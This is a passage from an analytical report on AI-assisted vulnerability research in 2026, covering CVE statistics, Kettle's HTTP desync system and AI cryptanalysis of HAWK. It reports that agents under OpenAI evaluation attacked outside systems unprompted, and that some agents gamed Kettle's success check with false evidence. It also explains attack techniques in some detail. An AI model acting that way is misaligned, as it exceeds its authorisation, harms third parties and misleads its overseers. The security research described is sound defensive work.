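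Because the agent starts from a suspicion about the code, it can in principle find mistakes that never cause a crash. The cost of checking, however, favours looking for crashes. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of each real flaw as the cost of producing and checking a candidate, divided by the share of candidates that turn out to be real. Suppose a candidate costs $5 to produce and one in ten is real. If the candidates are memory errors that an automatic crash test can check for $1 each, a real flaw costs (5 + 1) / 0.1 = $60. If a person has to check each candidate, at $100 for an hour's work, a real flaw costs (5 + 100) / 0.1 = $1,050. With these invented figures, the same budget pays for finding more than 17 times as many memory errors as flaws that need human judgement.

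### Counting the flaws

Most public counts use CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) records, the standard catalogue of known flaws. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026 credited to an AI system, up from 268 in all of 2025. They counted a flaw if its advisory credited an AI system, or if an AI laboratory or security vendor listed the flaw as found by its own system.

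Those 2,290 records make up less than 3% of the year's records. The total for the same ten months more than doubled from a year earlier, from 39,638 to 89,749. AI probably accounts for a good part of the increase, but most records don't name any tool, so 2,290 is a minimum and nobody can say how large AI's share is.

The catalogue also lags far behind what the searches report. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations so that they could secure their own software, and it reported more than 23,000 findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* says the security firm VulnCheck could match only 126 published CVEs to the project. VulnCheck attributed 1,061 flaws in total to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, about the same rate as for other flaws.

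The credit for finding a flaw doesn't show how the person and the model divided the work, and few finders describe the split precisely. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) quotes one who did, Naveen Sunkavally, who found a serious flaw in the messaging software ActiveMQ after giving Claude a couple of basic prompts. He described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human".

Most of the reports from the best systems are real. Lbath and colleagues note that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed. The model did much worse on curl, a data-transfer program that people had already searched thoroughly for flaws. Curl's security team accepted one of the five vulnerabilities the model reported as "confirmed."

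### What kinds of flaw they are

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. It found that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered let an attacker run their own code on someone else's machine (remote code execution), compared with 26% of other flaws. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) adds that Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws as low risk, compared with 69% of the rest.

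Google's researchers concluded that AI is changing "the types and typical risk profiles" of the flaws that people discover, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. They found that AI-discovered flaws were more likely to allow remote code execution, but this does not by itself show new kinds of attack, because remote code execution can result from different kinds of flaw, including memory corruption and SQL injection. Google thinks the difference is largely due to researchers directing their agents at critical infrastructure, according to Mascellino (2026) in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. The comparison is also hard to weigh because CVE records have no standard tag for AI, so Google had to judge which flaws AI had likely found, and Mascellino gives the percentages without the number of flaws behind them.

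The security company Securin sorted a smaller sample by type of weakness. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026) compares 186 flaws, which their finders had publicly credited to AI, with two larger groups.

| Kind of flaw | AI-found (186) | 2026 flaws with a public exploit (1,654) | All 2026 flaws to that point (40,323) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | 50.1% | 9.8% | 18.4% |
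| Injection | 4.2% | 31.0% | 23.0% |

The figures are rough, because the same article elsewhere gives the share for memory corruption as 57.7% and the sample as 185. With either set of figures, memory corruption makes up a far larger share of the flaws AI finds than of the whole catalogue.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test on programs written in JavaScript, found that language models did best on familiar flaws such as SQL injection and command injection. They did worse on less dramatic problems, such as missing limits on how much of a resource a visitor can use. The injection results count against the view that models are good at finding memory errors but bad at finding injection flaws. Snyk sells a scanner that competes with the models, so it had no obvious reason to overstate their results on injection.

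A better explanation is that the high share of memory corruption in the table largely reflects how easy memory errors are to check. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that a model can verify a memory error with almost no effort, because the program crashes or an automatic memory checker reports the error, and that AI developers concentrate on these errors for this reason.

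Language models also find other kinds of flaws when people ask them to. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* describes an exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI in the first half of 2026. It relied on a logic error that ordinary scanners missed. Testing for crashes would have missed it too, but logic errors are a very old kind of flaw.

With *HoF-Bench* (2026), the company AISLE tried to measure something close to how much insight AI needed to find flaws. The benchmark contains 95 flaws that AISLE's own AI system had found in eight open-source projects. AISLE gave small, cheap language models the vulnerable code and told them which files to examine, but not what was wrong. A finding counted only if it identified the same cause, attack conditions and effect as the original. The best set-up rediscovered 65 of the 95 flaws.

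If a small model can find a flaw by reading the right file a few times, finding it required little beyond what the model had already learned. Most of the flaws AISLE found seem to have been like this. Naming the files made the test easier, since choosing where to look is a large part of finding flaws in a big project. The flaws that every model missed were mostly in infrastructure code written in C, and some of these may have required more reasoning to find.

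### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Finding a flaw and working out how to use it are different skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, reaches different conclusions about each.

To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview could often turn a flaw into full control over what a program does, which earlier models could seldom do.

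No public benchmark for discovery was hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at the flaws that 21 notable organisations had disclosed. The number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise may reflect heavier use of the models as well as greater ability, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use, and an earlier model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The curl result supports this suspicion, because several other AI tools had already searched that code and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

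New techniques are more likely to come from exploitation, since an exploit often has to get round defences in a way that nobody has before. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both said that Mythos Preview could chain several minor flaws into a serious attack. Building such a chain takes skill, but if the flaws exist in only one product, it gives attackers nothing to use elsewhere.

Epoch also reports that Mozilla judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers but said it did not find entirely new classes of vulnerability. This is the most direct evidence on new framings from anyone who read a large number of the model's findings, though most elite researchers have not found an entirely new class either.

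### Three well-known finds

The oldest of the famous flaws found by language models was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found the 27-year-old flaw, which let a stranger crash a machine over the network. The code that tracks which pieces of a message have arrived failed to check one end of a range. This was normally harmless, but it became dangerous because computer counters wrap round after reaching their maximum.

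Programmers have known for decades about missing range checks and about counters that wrap round, so the OpenBSD flaw is a new instance of known kinds of error. Finding how the two interacted was still impressive, because careful people had read the code many times. The flaw's age shows that it was hard to notice, or that few people had looked closely at that piece of code, but not that finding it required a new idea. Anthropic put the cost of about a thousand runs over OpenBSD at under $20,000, and these runs also produced several dozen other findings.

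The PHP flaws of October 2026 were far more serious. PHP is a programming language used by nearly 70% of websites. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that two flaws in it would have let attackers take over servers without a password. Wikipedia took some services offline until it could install the fix. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026), OpenAI said that Calif, the firm behind the Java find, had used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of the two.

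Both PHP flaws had existed for decades. Developers apparently knew about part of the problem already, since Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes a bug that had stumped human developers for two years before researchers with AI turned it into working exploits in two weeks. Researchers at the security firm Wiz said that demonstrating an attack took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". What was new, therefore, was mostly the way to get from a flaw to control of the server. Parts of that method may work against other software, which would make them a new technique. Until someone shows this, the PHP flaws are new instances that were unusually difficult to exploit.

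Lbath and colleagues add that three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. By one earlier estimate, other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-day flaws in a year. The PHP flaw had gone unnoticed for decades, so the most likely explanation for the three reports is that many people had acquired similar tools. A rumour could also have helped the later finders, as it could have in the Navier–Stokes case. Either way, the discovery didn't depend on one rare insight.

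The HTTP/2 Bomb comes closest to a new technique. HTTP/2 is a set of rules that browsers and web servers use to exchange pages. In security, a "bomb" is usually a small message that makes the recipient use a lot of memory or computing time. The HTTP/2 Bomb reportedly joins techniques that specialists had known for a decade, which would make it a combination in Boden's sense. It counts as a new technique if it works against servers from more than one maker, as attacks on shared rules often do.

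Unlike SQL injection, though, the HTTP/2 Bomb didn't give people a new kind of flaw to look for. They had already long been looking for small messages that exhaust a server.

### Cheap repetition or superhuman search

In *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, the security consultancy TrustedSec argued in August 2026 that the practical danger of AI is that it makes it easy to keep trying attack paths that people already understand. The title refers to a video game cheat that lets a player walk through walls. TrustedSec considers this the wrong expectation of AI attackers, because a model can't reason its way past a defence that works.

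Its main example is a flaw in WordPress, the software behind about half a billion websites. Adam Kues of the firm Searchlight Cyber gave four agents a clean copy of the code. He told them to look for a way to take over a typical installation without a password, try different approaches, and keep going if early attempts failed. They found a bug that let a request skip a safety check, and combined it with an SQL injection. After several more hours, they had used this to gain full control of the site.

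TrustedSec calls the work "legitimately impressive" but doesn't think the model found something no person could have found. Researchers tend to focus on the parts of a program they already expect to be interesting, and the agents went through a part that others had neglected. The final attack relied on a kind of flaw that had been publicly known for almost 28 years. TrustedSec also warns that someone else could run the same model on the same code and find nothing.

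Thomas Ptacek, a veteran security researcher, took a more dramatic view in his March 2026 essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*. He argued that a leading language model already contains knowledge of an enormous amount of source code, including how distant parts of large systems connect, and of every documented class of bug. An agent using the model can then find vulnerabilities by matching those patterns to the code and working out whether an attacker can reach the weak point. The agent can test its own ideas because an exploit either works or doesn't, and boredom doesn't limit its search. Ptacek thought a shortage of expert attention had partly protected software, and that this shortage was about to end.

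Ptacek and TrustedSec disagree very little about novelty. Ptacek's argument depends on *documented* classes of bug, so it would hold even if no model ever thought of a new one. TrustedSec accepts that tireless search finds what people missed. They disagree about how much that changes, and the evidence so far is mixed. Lbath and colleagues found that, where the age of the code is known, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in late 2026 as in 2025. This favours Ptacek, as does the fact that there is no sign that such flaws are running out. But the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first known attack hasn't noticeably shortened, which fits TrustedSec's point that an attacker needs more than a flaw.

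Ptacek's premises also leave open the possibility that a model could come up with a new framing, though neither of them argues for this. If a new framing can come from combining familiar facts, a model that knows how thousands of systems work has more facts to combine than any person. But an agent that matches code against known bug classes isn't looking for such combinations. To find one, it would have to notice that something was wrong even when the code fitted none of the known patterns.

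### What the catalogues can hide

If a model did find a new kind of flaw, the catalogues might not show it. CVE records normally classify flaws using a standard list of weakness types maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. That list had no specific entry for secrets that leak while a processor is guessing ahead until 2024, six years after Spectre became public. Before then, someone who filed such a flaw had to choose a broader type, such as a leak through differences that an outsider can observe. Spectre became well known anyway because its discoverers named it and explained why it was general. An agent's report on a flaw in one product may not name the flaw or explain why it is general.

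SQL injection could easily have disappeared in this way. A catalogue entry saying that one website mishandled a visitor's text would have been accurate but left out the idea. Breakdowns by weakness type have the same limitation. Lbath and colleagues found that disclosures rose in every class in 2026, but each report has to go into some class, so the pattern would be much the same whether or not a few reports contained a new idea.

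The selection of flaws begins well before anyone files a report. People ask agents to look for memory errors or a way in without a password, and reward programmes pay for flaws that their rules already describe. Later stages then remove findings that don't demonstrate a recognised kind of harm. This spares maintainers many worthless reports, and some of the claims that curl's team rejected were ordinary bugs with no effect on security. But Microsoft rejected the first report of SQL injection on similar grounds. A record filtered this way would contain few new framings even if the models often came close to one.

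The number of finds is also still small for an event this rare. At the hypothetical rate of one new class per 10,000 human discoveries, an equally inventive machine would have about an 80% chance of making 2,290 finds without discovering a new class (0.9999^2290 ≈ 0.80). For the 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, that chance would be only about 10%, so a complete review that found no new class would be some evidence that the models are less inventive than humans. But few of those findings have reached the public catalogue, and some will turn out to be false or duplicates.

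Agents have occasionally searched for flaws without anyone choosing the target. In July 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked other organisations' systems without being told to. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited previously unknown flaws. Their goal of gaining access was itself narrow, but nobody had told them which kinds of flaw to try. The logs of those attacks would be better evidence of what agents look for on their own than a catalogue of flaws that people asked them to find.

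Somebody would have to read the rest of the reports, ignoring the categories, and look for the same unfamiliar explanation in unrelated products. A language model could do most of the reading, as long as nobody asked it to sort the reports into the existing categories.

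## An experiment in inventing web attack techniques

Most searches with language models have been for known kinds of flaw, but James Kettle searched for new attack techniques. Kettle is director of research at PortSwigger, which makes Burp Suite, a set of tools for testing website security. In August 2026, at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences, he presented the HTTP Terminator, a system that invents possible attacks on web servers and tries them on real websites. Kettle (2026) reports in *Can AI do novel security research?* that the system invented new techniques without help, but that a person had to recognise its most important idea.

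Kettle chose the field he knew best because critics were likely to say that the system's discoveries weren't original. After four years of work on these attacks, he would know if the system presented public knowledge as a discovery, according to PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026).

### Where one web request ends

A large website usually has at least two servers in a row. The front-end server passes requests from many visitors, one after another, down a shared connection to a back-end server. Both servers have to work out where each request ends, and HTTP/1.1, an old but still common version of the web's rules, separates requests only weakly. Suppose the front-end server counts an attacker's request as 100 characters long and the back-end server counts it as 80. The back-end server then reads the last 20 characters as the start of the next request, which may come from another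 visitor.

Kettle calls this an HTTP desync attack, and others call it request smuggling. It lets an attacker change what another visitor's request does. In a worse version, the website matches responses to the wrong visitors and sends the attacker pages meant for other people, often with the credentials that keep those people logged in.

Kettle (2019) credits the security company Watchfire with first documenting the attack in 2005. His talk, *HTTP Desync Attacks*, revived the subject and quoted an earlier warning to researchers, "You will not earn bounties". So the basic idea, that two servers can disagree about where a request ends, was about 20 years old when Kettle built the HTTP Terminator. He sometimes speaks of new "classes" of desync, but most are subdivisions of that idea.

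The system mostly searched for triggers, which are features of a request that set off the disagreement. If one trigger works on servers from several makers, Kettle takes that as a sign of a significant discovery rather than one programmer's mistake. This test also separates new techniques from new instances. He also counted a trigger only after it had worked on a live website. A model that reads one server's code can easily produce original triggers, but most have little value because no realistic pair of servers is vulnerable to them.

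### A technique nobody had published

Before building the main system, Kettle tested whether language models could invent a technique that he had worked out but never published, so the models could not have learned it from their training data.

The technique solves a small practical problem. A front-end server sometimes rewrites characters before it passes a request on, and a tester outside can't see the rewritten version. But nearly every server rejects a header (one of the labelled lines at the top of a request) that is too long, so the tester can use the length limit to measure the change. In Kettle's example, the back-end server accepted a header of up to 64,040 characters. When he swapped two ordinary characters for an unusual pair, the limit fell to 64,030, so the front-end server must have made the pair ten characters longer. He calls this technique the protocol ruler.

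| What Kettle gave the models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A plain question about how to detect such rewriting | 0% |
| A narrower question, about one type of character, which also ruled out an easy but often unavailable method | 5% |
| A related idea, as inspiration | 0% |
| The related idea, with newer models including GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% |

The related idea had led Kettle to the protocol ruler. Two years earlier, he had found a way to tell whether a server tries to connect to a given address, by comparing how long the server takes to respond to a name of the maximum legal length and to a name one character longer. Both techniques use a length limit to reveal information, but the older models kept proposing attacks based on timing instead.

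Kettle doesn't say how many times he ran each question. If it was 20, then 5% is a single success, and a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 20 attempts about 36% of the time. The fall from 5% to zero could then be luck, although Kettle's reading of the failed answers supports his explanation. The rise to 30% is much less likely to be luck, because a model with a true rate of 5% would get at least six successes in only about one in 3,000 sets of 20 attempts. He says the hint now helps but gives no score for the newer models without it, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the hint and how much from better models.

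Even the 5% result is useful, because a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100, and 100 attempts cost very little. The hard part is then finding a good answer among the 100. Kettle could do this because he already knew the answer. He had also supplied the problem, and the narrower question specified which part of it to work on.

Others have begun to run similar tests. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches web security, describes one by Eddie Zhang, who used an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. Strix, an AI testing tool, ran autonomously for almost 12 hours without finding it. The task was easier than Kettle's in one respect, because the flaw was a new instance of a known kind, but Strix had to find the problem as well as solve it.

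### Why short fragments worked better

Kettle began the main search by asking a model for web requests that would expose bugs in servers, with "novel techniques only". He left out the usual names for desync attacks to avoid steering the model towards published ones, but this made little difference. The first request the model proposed contained two different values for its own length, which Kettle had already labelled the "classic approach" in his 2019 slides. Many of the others seemed to come straight from his own papers.

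The best of these proposals were also old, but obscure enough that someone new to the field might have mistaken them for discoveries. This is a good reason to be careful with claims of novelty from people who use a model outside their own speciality.

Kettle gave the model different material with each request, because repeating the same request 10,000 times would not have produced 10,000 new ideas. Security researchers often look for ideas in the RFCs, the standards documents that define how internet software should behave. Kettle took 138 RFCs covering the web and email and cut them into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. The model had to write one to five triggers based on each fragment, and 30,000 remained after the system removed duplicates. Kettle calls the method micro-inspiration.

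The protocol-ruler test suggested that a model fixes on whatever it is shown, so each extra sentence in a longer extract is another chance to pull it towards a familiar idea. A single obscure rule gives it less to fix on, and 15,000 different rules send the search in many different directions. The fragments lead the search to parts of the hypothesis space where neither the model nor an expert would normally look. They don't enlarge that space, because the model could have written any of these requests without them.

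The most successful trigger came from a line about a label that servers put on partial responses. Kettle writes that he would never have given that line much attention, because the label doesn't belong in a request and he had never seen that kind of header cause a desync. The model put the label in a request anyway. The model's original trigger, which also had an unusual structure, failed on every target. A simpler version worked on several makers' servers and exposed more than 200 websites, including an American bank's, so it counts as a new technique. By contrast, a fragment from an encryption standard led to a trigger that worked on only one website, which had an unconventional combination of servers.

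Kettle compared giving the model fragments with giving it no inspiration, but he doesn't report testing longer pieces of the same documents. His explanation of why short fragments work is a sensible inference from two experiments, but he didn't measure it directly. Newer models handled the hint better in the protocol-ruler test, so the advantage of short fragments may also shrink with newer models.

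### A test that looked only for a difference

Kettle had 30,000 candidates, so he needed a test that could run without him. He considers this test the most important part of such a system. If it raises too many false alarms, the real discoveries will be hard to find among them, but if it is too specific, it will find only what its builder expects.

His test starts with an ordinary request that always gets the same response from a website. The system then sends a candidate trigger over a separate connection, repeats the ordinary request, and checks whether the response has changed. One visitor's request should have no effect on another's, so a change means that the trigger has affected a request on a different connection.

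The test doesn't specify what the changed response should look like, so it can detect kinds of desync that Kettle doesn't know about. A second stage then tries to match the result to a known kind. Revizor tests processors on a similar principle. In both cases, people supplied a general rule about what must stay separate and used an automated search to find how real systems break it.

The system ran day and night on about 30,000 websites whose owners had authorised testing, mostly through programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. It found roughly 700 vulnerable targets, a little over 2%. Some of the flaws were in widely used products from F5, Citrix and BeyondTrust.

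The system can also combine triggers with one another and with random changes. Kettle says that, given enough time, it will try more than a billion combinations on each website. But he limited it to less than one request a second per site to avoid overloading them, and at that rate a billion requests would take more than 30 years. So the order in which it tries combinations still matters a great deal.

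In the next stage, agents tried to turn each trigger into a demonstrated attack. Kettle calls the models' understanding of this work "terrible". Even the strongest made beginners' mistakes, such as taking a server's normal behaviour for a vulnerability. When he used fixed code to decide whether an attack had succeeded, some agents got round it by submitting evidence that matched the attacker's own response instead of a victim's. Kettle closed these gaps until no false positives remained. Despite their weak grasp of the subject, the models helped to find many new triggers, most likely because the test was good.

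In a smaller project, an agent listed sixteen ideas for making one known attack more reliable, and the system tested all of them on every target. Only one worked, and it was very effective on one broad group of servers. Kettle counts it as a new exploitation technique that the system invented and proved by itself.

Kettle's summary of the autonomous results is modest compared with the number of vulnerable sites. He lists many new triggers, one new pattern and the one exploitation technique. The pattern involves requests that contain the same length value twice. One server treated such a request as having no length, even though the value was correct.

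That pattern nearly went unnoticed. The system had invented triggers of this type months earlier, but a bug in the testing software damaged every one of them before it reached a website. Kettle found the pattern separately while investigating an odd response from a Meta server. Two collaborators then used it successfully on another company's login server. Kettle wondered why the HTTP Terminator hadn't already broken into that server, and found the bug. Nothing inside the system could have revealed that the search had found the pattern and faulty testing had rejected it.

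### Following up odd results

Kettle says he had always used one finding as the starting point for the next, without realising how much he depended on this approach. In *Browser-powered desync attacks* (APNIC, 2022), he described how four separate vulnerabilities led him to an earlier kind of desync attack, and remarked that discoveries "often appear to come out of nowhere". The HTTP Terminator logged where each idea came from, which made these chains of findings easier to see, as in the following example.

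1. A bug in the testing software garbled a request. On an investment website, the garbled version caused a memory leak, in which a server sends out data it should have kept to itself. The system noticed only because the site's responses also happened to vary at random, which looked like a desync.
2. Kettle realised that the system must be setting off many kinds of dangerous behaviour and ignoring all of them except desyncs. He added a check for responses that mixed readable text with raw data.
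3. The new check found more leaks. It also found a server that sent two different responses to a single request. Kettle calls this response forking and regards it as effectively a new class of desync, because it needs no disagreement about length. He could not exploit it on that server.
4. While looking for a server where he could, he added checks for signs of a second response inside the first. These exposed a previously unknown flaw in Apache Traffic Server, a program that large websites use to pass on and store pages.

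The last step depended on a good deal of luck. Contrary to its instructions, the model had written a request meant for a different kind of attack, and a random change then made it work. Kettle reports that the developers have fixed the flaw. However, The Hacker News found no public entry under the flaw's catalogue number on 7 August, according to the Thai Red Cross Society's *AI Assisted HTTP Terminator ค้นพบเทคนิค HTTP Desync รูปแบบใหม่และ Zero Day* (2026).

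At every step of this chain, Kettle decided which oddities meant something and changed the software to look for more of them. People also had to notice the odd result in the robot scientist Adam's data, but Kettle could work much faster because he could turn a hunch into a new check and run it across thousands of websites. He thinks the system might manage some of these chains alone if it could edit its list of suspicious signs, which he had hard-coded. Nobody has shown this yet, and he expects the number of false alarms to be a problem.

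### Shared-parser confusion

Kettle also tried to automate the follow-up. He gave a model the evidence for each finding, along with the fragment that had inspired it, and asked for one to three explanations of what had happened. He then asked it to assess whether any of them mattered for security beyond that trigger, and to develop the idea as far as it could.

The model made useful small connections but struggled with larger ones that Kettle could see. Telling it that it wasn't thinking big enough helped a little. The new triggers it suggested led only to minor findings, perhaps because the first 30,000 had already covered most of the possibilities. As an afterthought, Kettle had also asked the model for ideas for attacks other than desyncs. The system couldn't test these, so he read them himself. Two seemed worth further research, though nobody has yet shown that they do harm. A third was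 what he now calls shared-parser confusion.

A parser is code that reads a message and determines what each part means. Web servers read requests from visitors, and many also read responses from other servers. Requests and responses look similar, so programmers often use the same parser for both. But some of the web's rules apply only to responses. If a request contains something that only a response should contain, the shared parser may act on it anyway.

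The model reached this idea while explaining why the label for partial responses had caused desyncs. Its explanation was that the rule about the label "was written for responses", and that a parser shared between requests and responses would apply it to requests by mistake. On some runs, it also claimed more generally that an attacker could use a request to exploit any feature meant for responses.

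That claim applies to much more than desyncs. It gives testers a new place to look, since they can try every feature of a response in a request. It also explained some behaviour that had puzzled Kettle, such as servers acting on an instruction to set a cookie in a request, where it makes no sense. He considers it one of the project's most significant discoveries.

A desync trigger, like the text of an SQL injection, doesn't contain the idea behind it, but here a machine wrote that idea out in words. The processor-testing tools couldn't have done this, because their vocabularies consisted of instructions and events. The model's makers trained it on ordinary language, which can express the idea in one sentence, but nobody chose that vocabulary to make this answer easy. The fact that the model did express the idea, even if only some of the time, is therefore more informative than its ability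 to do so.

Kettle supplied much of the process, however. He picked the field and the documents, and he told the model to extrapolate "beyond the attack class", which is the kind of leap it made. He had also built the test that produced the evidence. That test could confirm that the label worked on many websites, but it could not score a general claim about parsers.

The human contribution is clearest in recognizing which idea mattered. The model's sentence was one of several suggestions, and nothing marked it as important. If the model stated the general idea in one run out of five, someone who read a single run would probably have missed it, and someone who read all five without Kettle's background might have passed over it. Kettle also validated the idea and searched for earlier work. By his account, "Neither of us would have discovered it alone".

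The closest earlier work Kettle found was by the security researcher Orange Tsai, who published a set of attacks on the Apache web server in 2024. One of them used an instruction that normally appears in responses to make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Kettle says the overlap is only partial, because Orange Tsai concentrated on Apache and did not turn the trick into an attack that works on unrelated servers. That seems a fair distinction, but Kettle is judging the originality of his own project. Orange Tsai's article had also been public for two years before the experiment, so the model may have learned from it. If so, the model's contribution was to generalise from a published example.

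It is still unclear whether shared-parser confusion is a new framing. It makes a whole kind of mistake visible and suggests where to find more. But security people have long known that software can misread a message by applying the wrong rules, so a sceptic could call it a new technique within that older family. The answer may depend on what people do with the idea, which has been public for only four months. Even so, it is the strongest candidate so far for a new framing that a language model put into words.

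### One expert and one field

The experiment had no control group, so we don't know what Kettle would have found by hand in the same time, or what the system would have found with a less experienced person reading its output. As a rough comparison, his paper from the year before, *HTTP/1.1 must die*, introduced several new classes of desync attack, and the newsletter tl;dr sec reports that the work earned $350,000 in rewards. Measured by new classes alone, the year with the HTTP Terminator was not obviously better, since its one new class of desync is still unproven. Shared-parser confusion may turn out to matter more than any of these desync classes.

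Kettle's expertise made him a good judge of whether a trigger was new, but the result may also have depended on it. He built his own research habits into the system, and another builder might not have known which habits mattered. The field also suited the method, because it has thousands of pages of precise rules to draw on and a test takes seconds. Kettle advises researchers who want to avoid competition from AI to choose a subject where automatic evaluation is extremely difficult.

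PortSwigger has a commercial interest in the result. In *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, a post on the company's website, Hughes (2026) moves from the research to Burp AT, PortSwigger's new AI testing product, and says Kettle's work helped to shape it. Three months before the conference talks, PortSwigger sponsored a podcast episode, *James Kettle built an AI hacker*, in which Wilson (2026) interviewed Kettle about turning the research into a product. These commercial ties are a reason to treat the broader claims with some caution, but Kettle published the system's source code and reported in detail failures that a sales pitch would probably have left out, including the 0% scores and the bug that hid his best pattern.

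Outside commentators mostly accepted the results and stressed the human contribution. PentesterLab (2026) called the web research good but considered the method the bigger lesson, and described AI as "a research partner, not a replacement". It also reported that the security firm elttam, studying a different program, had found models much more useful once a person picked a promising direction. Wilson (2026), in *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs*, concluded that AI can do novel security research, though not from a single prompt. WIRED's headline, reproduced in WorldPing's *The Most Dangerous AI Hacking Techniques Still Have Humans in the Loop*, made much the same point.

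Most of what the HTTP Terminator did on its own fits TrustedSec's view that AI mainly makes it easy to keep trying known attacks, because the system tried a great many variations on an attack from 2005. Shared-parser confusion fits that view less well.

None of these commentators repeated the experiment, but part of it would be easy to repeat. Someone could mix the model's sentence about parsers with a few hundred of its other suggestions, and ask several web security experts who haven't heard of the idea to pick out the most important. If most of them chose it, that would show that experts other than Kettle could recognise its importance. Giving language models the same test would show whether they could too.

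## Attacks on ciphers found with AI

Kettle had to decide which of his system's ideas mattered. Cryptanalysis, the search for ways to break ciphers and other cryptographic schemes, depends less on one expert's judgement. In 2026, language models found attacks that specialists had missed for years. The published attacks mostly extend approaches that people had already developed. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had also found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but they are keeping the details secret.

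### Why ciphers make a good test

Designers normally publish everything about a cipher except the keys, so attackers have a complete description of it. The US standards agency NIST also runs competitions in which experts spend years trying to break candidate schemes before anyone relies on them. When a model breaks a scheme that has survived several rounds of such a competition, we can't explain the result by a lack of earlier attempts.

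Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) point to another advantage in *CryptanalysisBench*. Cryptographers define security as a game with exact rules. In one such game, the attacker may ask for encryptions of any messages and wins by working out the key. A computer can hold the key, run the game and check whether the attacker has won. This evaluator is much broader than a crash detector because it accepts any attack that works, including one based on a new idea.

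Running an attack to check that it works is only possible if the attack is fast enough, however. If designers promise that breaking their cipher takes 2^128 steps and someone finds a way to do it in 2^90, cryptographers consider the cipher broken. No computer can carry out that attack, so somebody has to check the argument that it would work.

The benchmark contains 191 schemes, mostly from NIST competitions. Five models each broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes that had known practical attacks. Some of this could be recall, so the team read the models' working. In many cases the models had found a different weakness or a variant of the published attack. Each model also broke between 6 and 12 schemes at full strength for which the team knew of no practical attack. Some of these schemes had left their competitions early and received little attention since, which makes this result less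 impressive than it sounds.

In the most striking case, two Claude models independently found the same design flaw in SpoC, a cipher made for small devices. The flaw lets an attacker recover the whole 128-bit key. One of those models, Mythos 5, also found an attack that exposed an error in the published security proof of the KINDI scheme. Both findings are new instances rather than new kinds of attack, because each concerns a mistake in one scheme. Three of the benchmark's eight authors work at Anthropic, but anyone can run the attacks to check that they work.

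### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which let anyone with a public key check that a message came from the holder of the matching private key. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had reached the third round of a NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

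HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The grid has equal spacing and perpendicular axes, but the public key describes it in a skewed way that hides the axes. Anyone who recovers them can forge signatures. The standard attack searches for the shortest steps between points, and the computation it needs doubles with about every 3.4 dimensions added to the search. An attack that can search fewer dimensions at once therefore needs much less computation.

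A symmetry of the grid is a way of moving it so that every point lands where a point was before. Some of HAWK's symmetries are obvious from its design and don't help an attacker. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK* that knowing any other symmetry would roughly halve the number of dimensions, and with it the number of bits of security. They did not establish whether an attacker could find one.

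Mythos Preview found a way to do so. HAWK's coordinates belong to a number system with several reflections that rearrange the numbers but preserve the arithmetic. Earlier attacks on this type of problem had used only the most familiar reflection, complex conjugation. The new attack compares the private key with its mirror image under a different reflection. Without the private key, the attacker can still use the public key to construct a second, smaller lattice in which the result of this comparison is one of the shortest steps between points. Finding that step reveals the symmetry, and van Gent and Pulles's method then leads to a working key.

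The designers of HAWK-512, a version intended for real use, had calculated that an attacker would need to search 452 dimensions at once. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, reduce this to 257. By the standard estimate, each search then takes about 2^57 times less work. They prove that the full attack takes at most 2^108 steps, down from 2^150, and estimate that it really takes about 2^81, which is still too many to carry out.

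For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a challenge, the attack reduced the computation required from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. Straznickas and Weis used the attack to recover private keys and confirmed that the keys produced valid signatures.

### How much of the idea people had supplied

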